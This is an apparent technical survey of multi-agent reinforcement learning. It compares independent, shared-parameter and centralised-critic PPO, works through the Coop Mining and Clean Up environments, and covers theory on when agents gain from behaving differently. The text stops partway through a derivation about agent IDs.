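# Independent Learners, Shared Networks and Centralised Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Returns and Diversity of Behaviour

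## The three ways of training, and the choices behind them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents act in the same environment and improve by trial and error. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot in a team, a soldier in a strategy game or a miner on a simulated map. The environment gives numerical rewards, and the agents learn by changing their behaviour to collect more of them.

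The designer of such a system has to decide how the agents learn together. Each agent can have its own neural network, all agents can share one network, or training can add a value function that has access to every agent's information and is used only during training. These arrangements are commonly called independent PPO, shared-parameter PPO and MAPPO. All three extend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves an agent's behaviour. The choice between them is especially open in mixed-resource environments, where several kinds of resource differ in payoff, in who benefits or in how many agents it takes to collect them. Agents there may have reason to do different things, so it matters both what returns each arrangement achieves and how alike it makes the agents.

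### The game and its vocabulary

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine environments for studying cooperation, models the agents' interaction as a partially observable Markov game with $N$ players. At each step, agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i = O(s,i)$ of part of the environment's state $s$ and chooses an action $a^i$. The environment then draws its next state from a probability distribution that depends on $s$ and all the agents' actions, and gives agent $i$ a reward $r^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$. If all agents always receive the same reward, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024) starts his account of cooperative learning from this model in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*.

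A policy $\pi_i$ is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what agent $i$ observes, $o$, into probabilities over its actions. Amato warns that a policy using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory, so $o$ may be a single observation or a history of them.

An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. The group's return is the sum of all the agents' returns. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so agent $i$ maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r^i_t$. Guo and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

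### Two environments: Coop Mining and Clean Up

Two games from SocialJax serve as running examples. In Coop Mining, six agents move over a grid, each seeing 11 by 11 cells, and two kinds of ore appear at random on empty cells. Iron needs one miner and gives a reward of 1. Gold gives 8 to each miner, but only if two to four agents mine it within a three-step window. The first strike leaves the gold "partially mined", and its colour brightens to signal this to nearby agents. If nobody joins, or too many do, the gold returns to its original state and nobody gets a reward.

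In each step, an empty cell produces iron with probability 0.0004 and gold with probability 0.00016, so iron is two and a half times as common. An agent cannot collect gold alone, but a gold ore is worth 16 to the group when two agents mine it and 32 when four do. The gold on the map is therefore worth up to about thirteen times as much as the iron.

Clean Up has seven agents and one thing to collect, apples, each worth 1 to the agent who picks it. The apples grow in an orchard whose yield depends on a nearby river. The river stays clean for the first 50 steps, and after that one more of its tiles becomes polluted with probability 0.5 in each step. Agents have an action that removes a little pollution and pays nothing. With $f$ for the polluted fraction of the river, an apple regrows with probability

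$$P = \alpha \cdot \min\left(\max\left(\frac{f-\theta_d}{\theta_r-\theta_d},\,0\right),\,1\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest growth rate and $\theta_d$ and $\theta_r$ are thresholds for depletion and restoration. Guo and colleagues describe $\theta_d$ as the lower end of the pollution range and $\theta_r$ as the upper end. Taken literally, that would make apples grow faster beside a dirtier river, the reverse of the game they describe in words. The default values from Melting Pot, the older suite on which SocialJax draws, settle which way the formula runs. *Clean Up*, the documentation of a port of the Melting Pot game, lists 0.4 for depletion, 0.0 for restoration and 0.05 for $\alpha$. On those numbers a spotless river gives a regrowth probability of 0.05, a river one-fifth polluted gives 0.025, and at two-fifths growth stops.

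Some agents have to clean, but each has an incentive to leave it to the others. Guo and colleagues report that apples grow only when the group has at least three cooperative agents.

### Critic, advantage and PPO's objective

Cleaning pays nothing at the moment an agent does it, and the apples come later, perhaps to others. To learn from delayed consequences, PPO trains a second network beside the policy. This network, the critic, predicts future return, and training is the only time it runs. Write $V_i(o)$ for the return agent $i$ can expect from observation $o$ under the current policies, and $Q_i(o,a)$ for the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$. The advantage is the difference:

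$$A_i(o,a) = Q_i(o,a) - V_i(o).$$

A positive advantage means that the action turned out better than the agent's usual behaviour in that position. PPO estimates it from the critic's error over one step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the critic predicts a future return of 3.0 for a miner standing beside iron. The miner takes the ore and receives 1, and the critic predicts 2.5 from the new position. Then $\delta = 1 + 0.99 \times 2.5 - 3.0 = 0.475$, and PPO makes taking the iron somewhat more likely next time. Most implementations also include the errors from many later steps in the estimate, $A_t = \sum_l (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$. The number $\lambda$, often 0.95, sets how much the estimate relies on the rewards the agent received rather than on the critic's predictions.

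PPO then changes the policy's weights $\theta$ so as to increase

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the recorded steps. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability that the new policy gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability the action had when the agent took it, so $\rho_t$ equals 1 before the update begins. The function $\mathrm{clip}$ limits the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2.

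Taking the minimum limits how much the objective rewards a change in an action's probability. Suppose an action had probability 0.25. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.30 and is flat after that. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the probability falls to 0.20. The limit doesn't apply to changes in the wrong direction. If the probability of an action with negative advantage has risen to 0.40, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update still pushes the probability back down.

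The critic learns at the same time by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the returns that followed. An entropy term favours policies that retain some randomness, so that the agents keep exploring.

### The three procedures

Independent PPO applies this recipe to every agent separately.

1. Give each agent its own policy network and its own critic, both with only that agent's observation as input.
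2. Let all agents act together for a fixed number of steps, and record each agent's observations, actions and rewards.
3. Compute each agent's advantages with its own critic.
4. Update each agent's two networks on that agent's records alone.
5. Throw the records away and return to step 2.

Shared-parameter PPO keeps the local inputs and merges the networks.

1. Create one policy network and one critic for everybody. An agent ID, an extra input that marks which agent the network is acting for, is optional.
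2. Let every agent act through the same policy network, each on its own observation.
3. Compute advantages agent by agent, with the common critic applied to each agent's observation.
4. Pool the records of all agents and update the two networks on the pool.
5. Throw the records away and return to step 2.

MAPPO, short for multi-agent PPO, changes the critic.

1. Create policies with local inputs, usually a single shared network, and a critic whose input covers all agents: their observations joined together, or the full state.
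2. Let the agents act, and record the critic's wider input along with everything else.
3. Compute advantages with the centralised critic.
4. Update the policy and the critic, then return to step 2 with fresh records.
5. When training ends, keep the policies and discard the critic.

Pooling the agents' experience gives a network more data for each update. Guo and colleagues train PPO on Clean Up with 256 copies of the game running for 1,000 steps between updates. A separate network for each agent would learn from 256,000 recorded steps per update, while a network shared by seven agents learns from 1,792,000.

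Under all three procedures, a trained agent acts using only its policy and its own observation. If a single controller picked every agent's action instead, the number of possible combinations would quickly become very large. In the Melting Pot version of Clean Up, each player has nine actions, so a controller for seven players would have to choose among $9^7$ combinations, about 4.8 million, at every step.

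### Three separate choices

Setting up any of these procedures involves three independent choices: whether the agents share weights, what information the critic receives, and whose reward the learning maximises. The procedures above do not determine the third choice. With an individual reward, each agent learns from what it earned itself, while with a common reward, every agent receives the group's total. In the SocialJax configuration for PPO, parameter sharing and shared rewards are separate settings, and a user can change either one alone.

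| Method | Policy weights | Critic's input | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | One set per agent | The agent's own observation | Individual or common |
| Shared-parameter PPO | One set for all agents | The agent's own observation | Individual or common |
| MAPPO | Usually one set for all; separate sets are possible | Information from all agents | Usually common; individual is possible |

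The choice of reward can matter more than the other two. In Clean Up with individual rewards, an agent that cleans gives up apples it could have picked, and SocialJax's learners collected almost no apples. With a common reward, the cleaner is also rewarded for apples that others pick. However, Guo and colleagues point out that agents then find it hard to tell which of their actions earned the reward, and that an idle agent receives as much as a busy one.

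The individual and common rewards are also the ends of a scale. In the reward exchange that Guo and colleagues test, each agent $i$ keeps a proportion $s$ of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so it learns from $s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$. Setting $s = 1$ gives the individual reward. Setting $s = 1/N$ gives everyone the group's average, which is the common reward divided by $N$.

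MAPPO needs some extra care when agents have individual rewards, because a single prediction of the group's return no longer matches any one agent's return. Amato notes that MADDPG, an older method with centralised critics, trains a separate critic for each agent when rewards differ.

The table also shows why a direct comparison of independent PPO and MAPPO is hard to interpret. In their usual forms, they differ both in whether agents share weights and in whether the critic is centralised, so either difference could cause a gap in return. Shared-parameter PPO differs from independent PPO only in sharing weights, and from MAPPO only in the critic, provided that all three use the same reward.

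### What papers mean by IPPO

The abbreviation IPPO has caused confusion from the start. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, presented independent PPO as a form of independent learning, but their agents shared the weights of both the policy and the critic. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, distinguished IPPO from MAPPO only by the critic's input. Both of their methods use a common reward and share weights whenever the agents have the same observation and action spaces. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, also describe both methods as sharing actor and critic networks among agents, and as differing in how they estimate the advantage.

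So when an article reports that IPPO matches MAPPO, the comparison is usually between two kinds of critic, with all agents sharing one policy. The result is little evidence about agents with separate networks. SocialJax, a newer paper, also uses shared weights for its main IPPO curves and puts the version without sharing in an appendix.

Researchers also disagree about whether the shared version is decentralised. Amato classes it as centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), since agents cannot pool their weights without some central step during learning. To his knowledge, nobody has formally defined CTDE, and he takes a broad view of it. His broader textbook, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which he revised in September 2026, still lists parameter sharing as a form of CTDE, as does *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). *The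 price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) instead classes both versions as decentralised training, though it calls the one with separate weights IPPO and the one with shared weights IPPO-PS.

The dispute over the category matters less than the details papers leave out, namely which variant they used and with which reward. "Independent PPO" is the clearest name for agents with separate networks, and "shared-parameter PPO" for the common variant in which agents share parameters. Where a paper uses only the name IPPO, readers can check its implementation section or configuration files for these details.

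### Learning among learners

Each agent learns while the others are learning. For agent $i$, the other agents are part of the environment, so the chance that an action leads to a given result depends on their policies. When those policies change, the environment changes for agent $i$ even though the rules of the game stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

In Coop Mining, for example, suppose a suitable number of partners joins an agent's strike on gold with probability $p$. The strike is then worth $8p$ on average, against 1 for a piece of iron at the same distance, so gold is the better target only if $p$ is above one-eighth. Early in training, when everyone acts almost at random, $p$ is probably tiny, and it makes sense for an agent to learn to leave gold alone. An agent that has learned this is also a poor partner, which keeps $p$ low for the others. If the group later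 comes to favour gold, a critic that has learned from the earlier period will undervalue it until new experience corrects the estimate.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a second difficulty: an independent learner cannot always tell randomness in the environment from another agent's exploration. A failed strike on gold looks the same to the learner whether partners are naturally scarce or one of them was trying something else.

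Sharing weights does not remove non-stationarity, since a single update changes the whole group. Clipping may ease it. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping from their algorithm and got poor results on all six StarCraft maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate did not make up for the loss. They argue that clipping suppresses drastic updates that would disrupt other learners, although they measured win rates and not non-stationarity itself.

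Sun and colleagues offer some theory for this. Standard PPO analysis guarantees improvement for a single agent in a fixed environment. They show that this guarantee fails when each agent computes its own ratio $\rho$, as in both IPPO and MAPPO, because the other agents' updates also change the environment. The joint probability of a combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities, so the changes multiply. If six agents each raise the probability of their action by the permitted 20%, the combination becomes almost three times as likely.

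Sun and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting the sum of the policy changes over all agents. Their lower bound on an agent's improvement includes a penalty that grows with the number of agents $N$ and with this summed change, which suggests a narrower clipping band for larger groups. In their StarCraft experiments, performance depended strongly on matching the band to the number of agents.

The proof assumes that the team shares one reward and that the agents' local states together make up the full state of the environment. Coop Mining or Clean Up with individual rewards is not certain to meet either condition. In these games, a small step by every agent can still leave the group worse off, for instance if each learns to clean a little less.

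## Checking whether the environment rewards agents for acting differently

Before comparing the diversity of trained agents' behaviour, it helps to check whether the group would earn more reward if its agents acted differently, because a low diversity score alone cannot show whether something has gone wrong. If three robots must all reach the same spot, the best behaviour is the same for each, and a training method that produces three near-identical policies has worked. If there are three spots to fill, robots that all head for the same one leave two empty, and their similarity suggests a fault in the training method or in what they can observe.

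*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) shows how to tell from the reward function whether an environment rewards agents for acting differently.

### Effort, task scores and the heterogeneity gain

The model has $N$ agents and $M$ tasks, where a task can be collecting one kind of resource. Agent $i$ puts an effort $r_{ij} \ge 0$ into task $j$, and its efforts add up to at most 1. The definition of effort depends on the environment, and can be, for example, an agent's closeness to a goal. The efforts form a matrix $A$ with one row per agent and one column $a_j$ per task.

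The team's reward comes from this matrix in two stages. An inner aggregator $T_j$ turns the efforts in column $a_j$ into a score for task $j$, and an outer aggregator $U$ combines the scores:

$$R(A) = U\big(T_1(a_1), \dots, T_M(a_M)\big).$$

Both aggregators must be symmetric, so that it makes no difference which agent supplied which effort, and non-decreasing, so that more effort never lowers the reward.

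A team acts alike when all the rows of $A$ are identical. Write $R_{\text{hom}}$ for the best reward with identical rows and $R_{\text{het}}$ for the best reward with any rows. The heterogeneity gain is

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}.$$

It can't be negative, because a team that is free to differ can still choose identical rows.

In one example, two agents each divide one unit of effort between two resources. One agent is enough to collect a resource, so each resource's score is the larger of the two efforts put into it. The team needs both resources, so its reward is the smaller of the two scores. If the agents act alike, each putting $c$ into the first resource and $1-c$ into the second, the scores are $c$ and $1-c$, and the reward is at most 1/2, at $c = 1/2$. If each agent puts all its effort into a different resource, both scores are 1 and so is the reward. The heterogeneity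 gain is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. If agents can't divide their effort, acting alike means choosing the same resource. The other resource then scores 0, so the reward is 0 and the gain rises to 1.

A different aggregator can remove the gain. If the team received the larger of the two scores, both agents could work on the first resource and earn 1, and splitting up would not earn more. If a resource's score were the smaller of the two efforts, because collecting it took both agents, splitting up would earn nothing, and the agents would reach the best reward, 1/2, by acting alike.

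### How the shape of the reward decides the gain

The general rule depends on how a task's score changes when agents divide the same total effort less evenly. For example, two agents can split one unit of effort evenly, as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, or unevenly, as $(1, 0)$. A function is Schur-convex if making the efforts more unequal, with the same total, never lowers its value, and Schur-concave if this never raises it. Either property is strict if the value always changes, except when the efforts are only rearranged among the agents.

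The sum of squares is strictly Schur-convex, and gives 1 for $(1,0)$ and 1/2 for $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The sum of square roots is strictly Schur-concave, and gives 1 and about 1.41 for the same two vectors. The plain sum gives 1 for both, and is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave, but neither strictly. A score that sums $g(r_{ij})$ over the agents is Schur-convex if $g$ is convex and Schur-concave if $g$ is concave.

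Amir and colleagues prove three theorems for efforts that agents can divide freely.

**Specialists do better at each task.** If every $T_j$ is strictly Schur-convex and $U$ strictly increases with every score, then $\Delta R > 0$, unless every best way of acting alike puts the whole team on a single task. The proof starts from the best identical rows and concentrates each task's total effort in fewer agents. This raises at least one score and lowers none, so $U$ increases.

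If every $T_j$ is Schur-concave, then $\Delta R = 0$ for any $U$. Starting from any allocation, we can replace each agent's effort on each task with the average across agents. This makes the rows identical without lowering any score.

Suppose that scores are never negative, that a task without effort scores 0, and that the scores always add up to the same constant $C$. If $U$ is strictly Schur-convex, then $\Delta R = 0$, because the reward is highest when one task scores $C$ and the others score 0, and the team can achieve this by working on that task together.

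The exception in the first theorem matters in practice. If each task's score is the sum of squared efforts and the team's reward is the sum of the scores, two agents receive $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ whether they work on the same task or on separate tasks, so specialising does not increase the reward. If the reward is instead the sum of the square roots of the scores, agents that act alike receive at most $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while agents on separate tasks still receive 2. Acting differently tends to increase the reward when the inner aggregator is convex and the outer one concave, meaning that specialists do each task better and the team needs several tasks done.

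The gains for three common aggregators make this concrete:

| Outer $U$ | Effort | $T = \min$ | $T = \text{mean}$ | $T = \max$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min | Divisible | 0 | 0 | $(M-1)/M$ |
| min | All on one task | 0 | $\lfloor N/M \rfloor / N$ | 1 if $N \ge M$, otherwise 0 |
| mean | Divisible | 0 | 0 | $(M-1)/M$ |
| mean | All on one task | 0 | 0 | $(\min\{M,N\}-1)/M$ |
| max | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

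Amir and colleagues derive these entries case by case, since min and max don't meet the strict conditions of the theorems. The two entries $(M-1)/M$ also hold only when there are at least as many agents as tasks. With two agents, three tasks and $U = \min$, one agent must split its effort between two tasks, so the team earns 1/2, compared with 1/3 if both agents act alike. The gain is 1/6, whereas the formula gives 2/3.

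### What trained teams earned

The theorems are about the best result a team could achieve, which training may not reach. Amir and colleagues therefore used MAPPO to train two teams in each environment, one with a separate network per agent and one with a shared network, and subtracted the shared-network team's result from the other's. This measured gain compares separate networks with a shared one, whereas $\Delta R$ compares ways of behaving.

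The first environment is a one-step game without observations, in which four agents allocate effort to four tasks. In Multi-goal-capture, agents move towards goals, and their effort is their relative closeness to each goal. In 2v2 Tag, two learning agents chase two scripted escapees, and effort is 1 for a capture and 0 otherwise. In the football drill, one agent should attend to the ball and the other to an opponent, and the aggregated reward is only part of the team's reward. Reward scales differ between environments, so the numbers below can be compared only within a row.

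| Environment | min of max | mean of max | min of mean | mean of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step game, divisible effort | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| One-step game, one task each | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.00 | 0.25 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Multi-goal-capture | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 2v2 Tag | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.68 ± 0.24 | −0.02 ± 0.06 |
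| Football | 1.76 ± 0.72 | 1.18 ± 0.11 | not reported | 0.01 ± 0.07 |

"Min of max" means $U = \min$ and $T = \max$, as in the worked example, and the figures are means and standard deviations over six or nine training runs. When each agent worked on one task, the gains in the one-step game matched the predictions exactly. When agents could divide their effort, the predicted gain was 0.75 for both combinations with $T = \max$, and the gains after training were close to that. The evidence is weakest for the mean of max in 2v2 Tag, where the variation between runs was four times the gain.

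Some measured gains were negative, although $\Delta R$ itself cannot be. In a one-step game with eight agents and eight tasks, one reward function gave a reward only if all eight agents chose the same task. Acting alike is optimal there, and the team with separate networks scored 0.75 ± 0.5 lower than the team with a shared network. Amir and colleagues attribute this to learning speed, since eight separate networks take longer to settle on a common choice. They found that more training moved the negative gains towards zero.

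Specialists can also do worse than generalists when the training budget is small. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm rather than PPO to produce controllers for a foraging robot swarm. With a limited number of evaluations, the controllers evolved for single subtasks failed to cooperate efficiently and did worse than generalists evolved for the whole task.

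The measured gain also depends on what the agents can observe. In Multi-goal-capture with the min of max, agents sharing a network went to the midpoint between the goals, which is the best they can do while acting alike. Amir and colleagues then gave them a sensor for nearby agents and increased its range from 0 to 0.35 over four runs. The gain shrank and eventually disappeared as the range grew, even though the reward still favoured different behaviour, because agents that sense each other can use the same network to choose different goals. A measured gain of zero can therefore mean either that the environment doesn't reward different behaviour or that agents sharing a network can already produce it.

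### Searching for the answer during training

Many environments are too complicated to write down as two aggregators. For these, Amir and colleagues built Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), which adjusts an environment until difference pays as much as possible:

1. Let a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network act in an environment with adjustable parameters $\theta$.
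2. Compute the first team's return minus the second's.
3. Differentiate this gap through the simulator and move $\theta$ in the direction that widens it.
4. Continue training both teams with an ordinary algorithm such as MAPPO, and repeat.

HetGPS can also move $\theta$ the other way to find environments in which a shared network is enough. In the tests, $\theta$ was two numbers that set the curvature of the inner and outer aggregators in Multi-goal-capture. Each aggregator was a mean when its number was zero, and approached max as the number rose and min as it fell. Starting from two means, HetGPS pushed the inner aggregator towards max and the outer one towards min, in line with the theory. It did the same in three runs that started from the opposite arrangement. The search made training about a quarter slower.

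HetGPS has been tried only on rewards, although it could in principle adjust any differentiable feature of an environment. It also needs a differentiable simulator. Because it adjusts the environment according to the measured gain, it might favour one in which the shared network merely learns slowly.

Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the environment fixed and search for how differently the agents should act in it. Each agent's policy has a shared part and a part specific to that agent, and a scaling factor on the specific part sets how much the agents' actions differ on the same observations. During training, the algorithm varies the target difference slightly up and down and moves it in whichever direction raises the team's return.

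With three agents and one goal, the measured diversity settled near zero. With two goals it settled at about 0.8, and with three at 1.2 to 1.3, including when it started from two other values. It stayed low in a task where three agents balance a package on a platform. When agents on that task were left to diversify freely, their behaviour became more different while their reward fell, so diversity alone is not evidence that the environment rewards it.

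The method is limited as a check because it can settle on a local optimum and because the return also changes for reasons unrelated to diversity. Because it requires continuous actions, it would need adapting for grid games such as Clean Up.

### Which resource tasks reward difference

In level-based foraging, a standard test environment, whether agents gain by acting differently depends on how many are needed to collect an item. Agents collect food items on a grid, and an item of level $L$ needs a combined skill of $L$ on its cell. Amir and colleagues analyse the case in which every agent has skill 1. At level 1, agents that all stand on the same cell collect one item, while $N$ agents spread over $M$ items collect up to $\min\{M, N\}$. At higher levels the team has to divide into groups of $L$. Six agents facing three items of level 2 can form three pairs and earn 6, compared with 2 if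 they all gather at one item. Six agents facing items of level 6 can form only one group, so they gain nothing by acting differently.

Agents also gain nothing by acting differently if their contributions add up and each agent can divide its own. In the team version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which commanders distribute troops over battlefields, only the total sent to each battlefield counts, so it does not matter whether one commander or two supplied it.

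| Kind of resource task | Does difference pay? |
|---|---|
| One agent is enough, and several sites are available | Yes |
| A group is needed, and the team can form only one | No |
| A group is needed, and the team can form several for several sites | Yes, between groups |
| Contributions add up, and agents can divide them freely | No |
| Contributions add up, every task is necessary, and agents do one thing at a time | Yes, unless switching is cheap |
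| Any single resource is as good as all of them | No |

The classification of Coop Mining and Clean Up is inferred from their rules, not from a measured gain. In Coop Mining, two miners near one gold ore and one iron ore earn 16 together if both strike the gold, but only 1 if they strike different ores. Gold therefore rewards acting together. With six miners and plenty of gold, two groups of three earn 48, and sending one miner to fetch iron lowers this to 41. All six should therefore mine gold, but not all at the same ore.

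If only one gold ore is in reach, the limit of four miners per ore reverses the answer. Four agents on the gold and two on iron earn 34, while six on the gold earn nothing. Whether acting differently increases the reward in Coop Mining depends on how much gold is nearby, and on whether "acting alike" means mining the same kind of ore or the same individual ore. The limit also breaks the theory's assumption that more effort never lowers the reward, so these cases need direct calculation.

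Clean Up needs both a clean river and someone to pick apples, which resembles the min of means. If each agent could do only one job for the whole episode, the gain in the table for seven agents and two tasks would be $\lfloor 7/2 \rfloor / 7 = 3/7$. If agents could switch freely between jobs, the gain would be 0, because everyone could spend the same share of the episode cleaning.

The real game lies between these cases, since switching jobs means walking between the river and the orchard. Suppose an agent that does both jobs loses a share $k$ of its time walking. Acting alike then earns $(1-k)/2$, while a team divided evenly into cleaners and harvesters earns 1/2, so the gain from dividing the jobs is $k/2$. This model leaves out that a cleaned river stays usable for a while, which makes taking turns easier.

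Groups have solved Clean Up both by taking turns and by dividing into lasting roles. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied groups of five human players and groups of five agents with separate networks and an added reward for keeping up a good reputation. Both kinds of group took turns, even though the game allows other solutions. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained language models on the team's return, giving each agent a private set of adjustable weights on top of a common frozen model. Their agents divided into cleaners and eaters without role labels. Agents with separate weights can therefore settle into lasting roles in Clean Up, but they don't always do so.

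### Where the reward is not enough

The theory assumes a team reward. With individual rewards, a positive gain shows that the group would benefit from a division of labour, but individual agents may have no incentive to do the unrewarded part, such as cleaning in Clean Up. If agents behave similarly in such a case, the cause may be the incentives rather than shared weights.

The theory also assumes that agents commit effort once and are rewarded immediately. Amir and colleagues extend it to longer episodes by applying the reward at each step, but the agents must still be able to reach the efforts they want. Amir and colleagues leave open how an environment's movement rules and bottlenecks affect the gain.

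Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, offer a partial answer for Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. They estimate how much faster the work goes if a second agent does the whole job in parallel. If subtask $i$ takes a fraction $f(i)$ of the time and a second agent speeds it up by a factor $s_i$, the overall speed-up is

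$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f(i)/s_i}.$$

If cooking takes half the time and the kitchen has one pot, a second agent can't speed up the cooking. The speedup is then $s = 1$ for cooking and $s = 2$ for everything else, which gives an overall speedup of $S = 1/(0.5 + 0.25) \approx 1.33$. A second pot raises $S$ to 2. Specialists do better when $S$ is low, because two agents doing the same job would get in each other's way.

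Across 3,200 kitchens, trained pairs specialised less where the predicted speed-up was higher (correlation −0.49). In a controlled set of small kitchens of equal size, the correlation was −0.67, and the prediction classified pairs as specialists or generalists with 91% accuracy. On larger maps, however, agents tended to specialise even where generalists would have been faster. The model also leaves out agents that switch roles, so it can't predict how much reward turn-taking would bring in Clean Up.

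## Choosing the weights: when one shared network can produce different behaviour

An environment can reward agents for acting differently without requiring them to have different weights. A shared policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ must give two agents the same action probabilities only when their inputs $o$ are the same. This is why separate networks lost their advantage in Multi-goal-capture once agents could sense each other from far enough away.

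In Coop Mining, two miners on opposite sides of the map see different cells, so if each has a gold ore nearby, a shared policy of walking towards the nearest gold sends them to different ores. In Clean Up, if all agents follow the rule "remove pollution if there is any within reach, otherwise look for apples", those at the river clean and the rest harvest.

Inputs other than location can also make agents behave differently. A policy with memory can act on what the agent has done before, and a designer can give the network a number for the agent's skill, a text describing its role, or an agent ID. Even agents with identical inputs can act differently, because each samples its own action from the shared probabilities. If two such agents happen to choose different jobs and each remembers its choice, a shared rule of repeating the last job keeps them in different jobs for the rest of the episode.

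Without an input that distinguishes the agents, a shared network can't assign a particular job to a particular agent. How much this lowers the return depends on how strictly the reward requires such an assignment.

### What identical inputs cost

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a one-step game to show how much return agents can lose by sharing one policy. Each of $n$ agents, where $n$ is even, picks action 0 or 1. The team receives a reward of 1 if the first half of the agents all pick one action and the second half all pick the other, and 0 otherwise. The game has a single state, so all agents have the same input.

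Agents with separate networks can earn 1 every time, because the first half can learn always to pick 0 and the second half always to pick 1. A shared network without IDs has only one number to set, the probability $p$ of picking 0. The agents draw their actions independently, so each of the two rewarded patterns occurs with probability $p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}$. The expected reward is

$$J(p) = 2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2} = 2\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{n/2}.$$

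The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4. The best shared policy therefore earns

$$J^*_{\text{share}} = 2\left(\tfrac14\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

That is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four, 1/32 for six and 1/128 for eight. More training can't improve on these figures, because the formula already uses the best possible value of $p$.

The two-agent game also shows how separate weights can reach a higher reward than shared ones. If agent 1 picks 0 with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, the team's expected reward is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. At $p = q = 1/2$ this is 1/2 with separate or shared weights. Separate networks can raise $p$ and lower $q$ by the same amount $d$, which increases the reward to $1/2 + 2d^2$, and eventually to 1 when $d = 1/2$. A shared network has to change both probabilities by the same amount in the same direction, so the reward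 drops to $1/2 - 2d^2$.

The loss is exponential because only two of the possible even splits earn a reward, and in both, each agent's action is fixed in advance. If every even split earned a reward of 1, the best shared policy would succeed with probability $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$. For eight agents that is 70/256, or 27%, instead of 0.8%. Clean Up is closer to this case, because the group needs a few cleaners and it doesn't matter which agents they are.

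Partial credit reduces the loss further. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) analyse a two-agent game that pays each agent 1 if their actions differ and 0.5 if they match. If both agents choose the first action with the same probability $p$, the expected payoff is $0.75 - (p - 0.5)^2$. The best shared policy is again a coin toss, but here it earns three-quarters of the maximum.

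Kuba and colleagues also tested sharing in training, on other tasks. Their algorithm HATRPO updates the agents' policies one after another, each taking account of the updates before it. They ran it on two simulated robot tasks in which two or six agents control different parts of one body. HATRPO converged to worse policies with shared weights than with separate weights, and the gap was wider with six agents. Even with shared weights, it did better than MAPPO. The wider gap fits the theory, but sharing also made training noisier and broke an assumption behind HATRPO's guarantee of improvement, so the experiment does not isolate the effect shown in the game.

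### What an agent ID makes possible

In the game above, adding an agent ID to the shared network's input removes the obstacle. The network can then choose action 0 for agents numbered up to $n/2$ and action 1 for the rest, which gives the team a reward of 1.

Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this. Suppose that no observation could ever reach more than one agent, so that every observation $\omega$ reveals which agent it belongs to. Call that agent $i(\omega)$. Any set of individual policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ can then be written as one policy:

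$$\pi(\omega, a) = \pi_{i(\omega)}(\omega, a).$$

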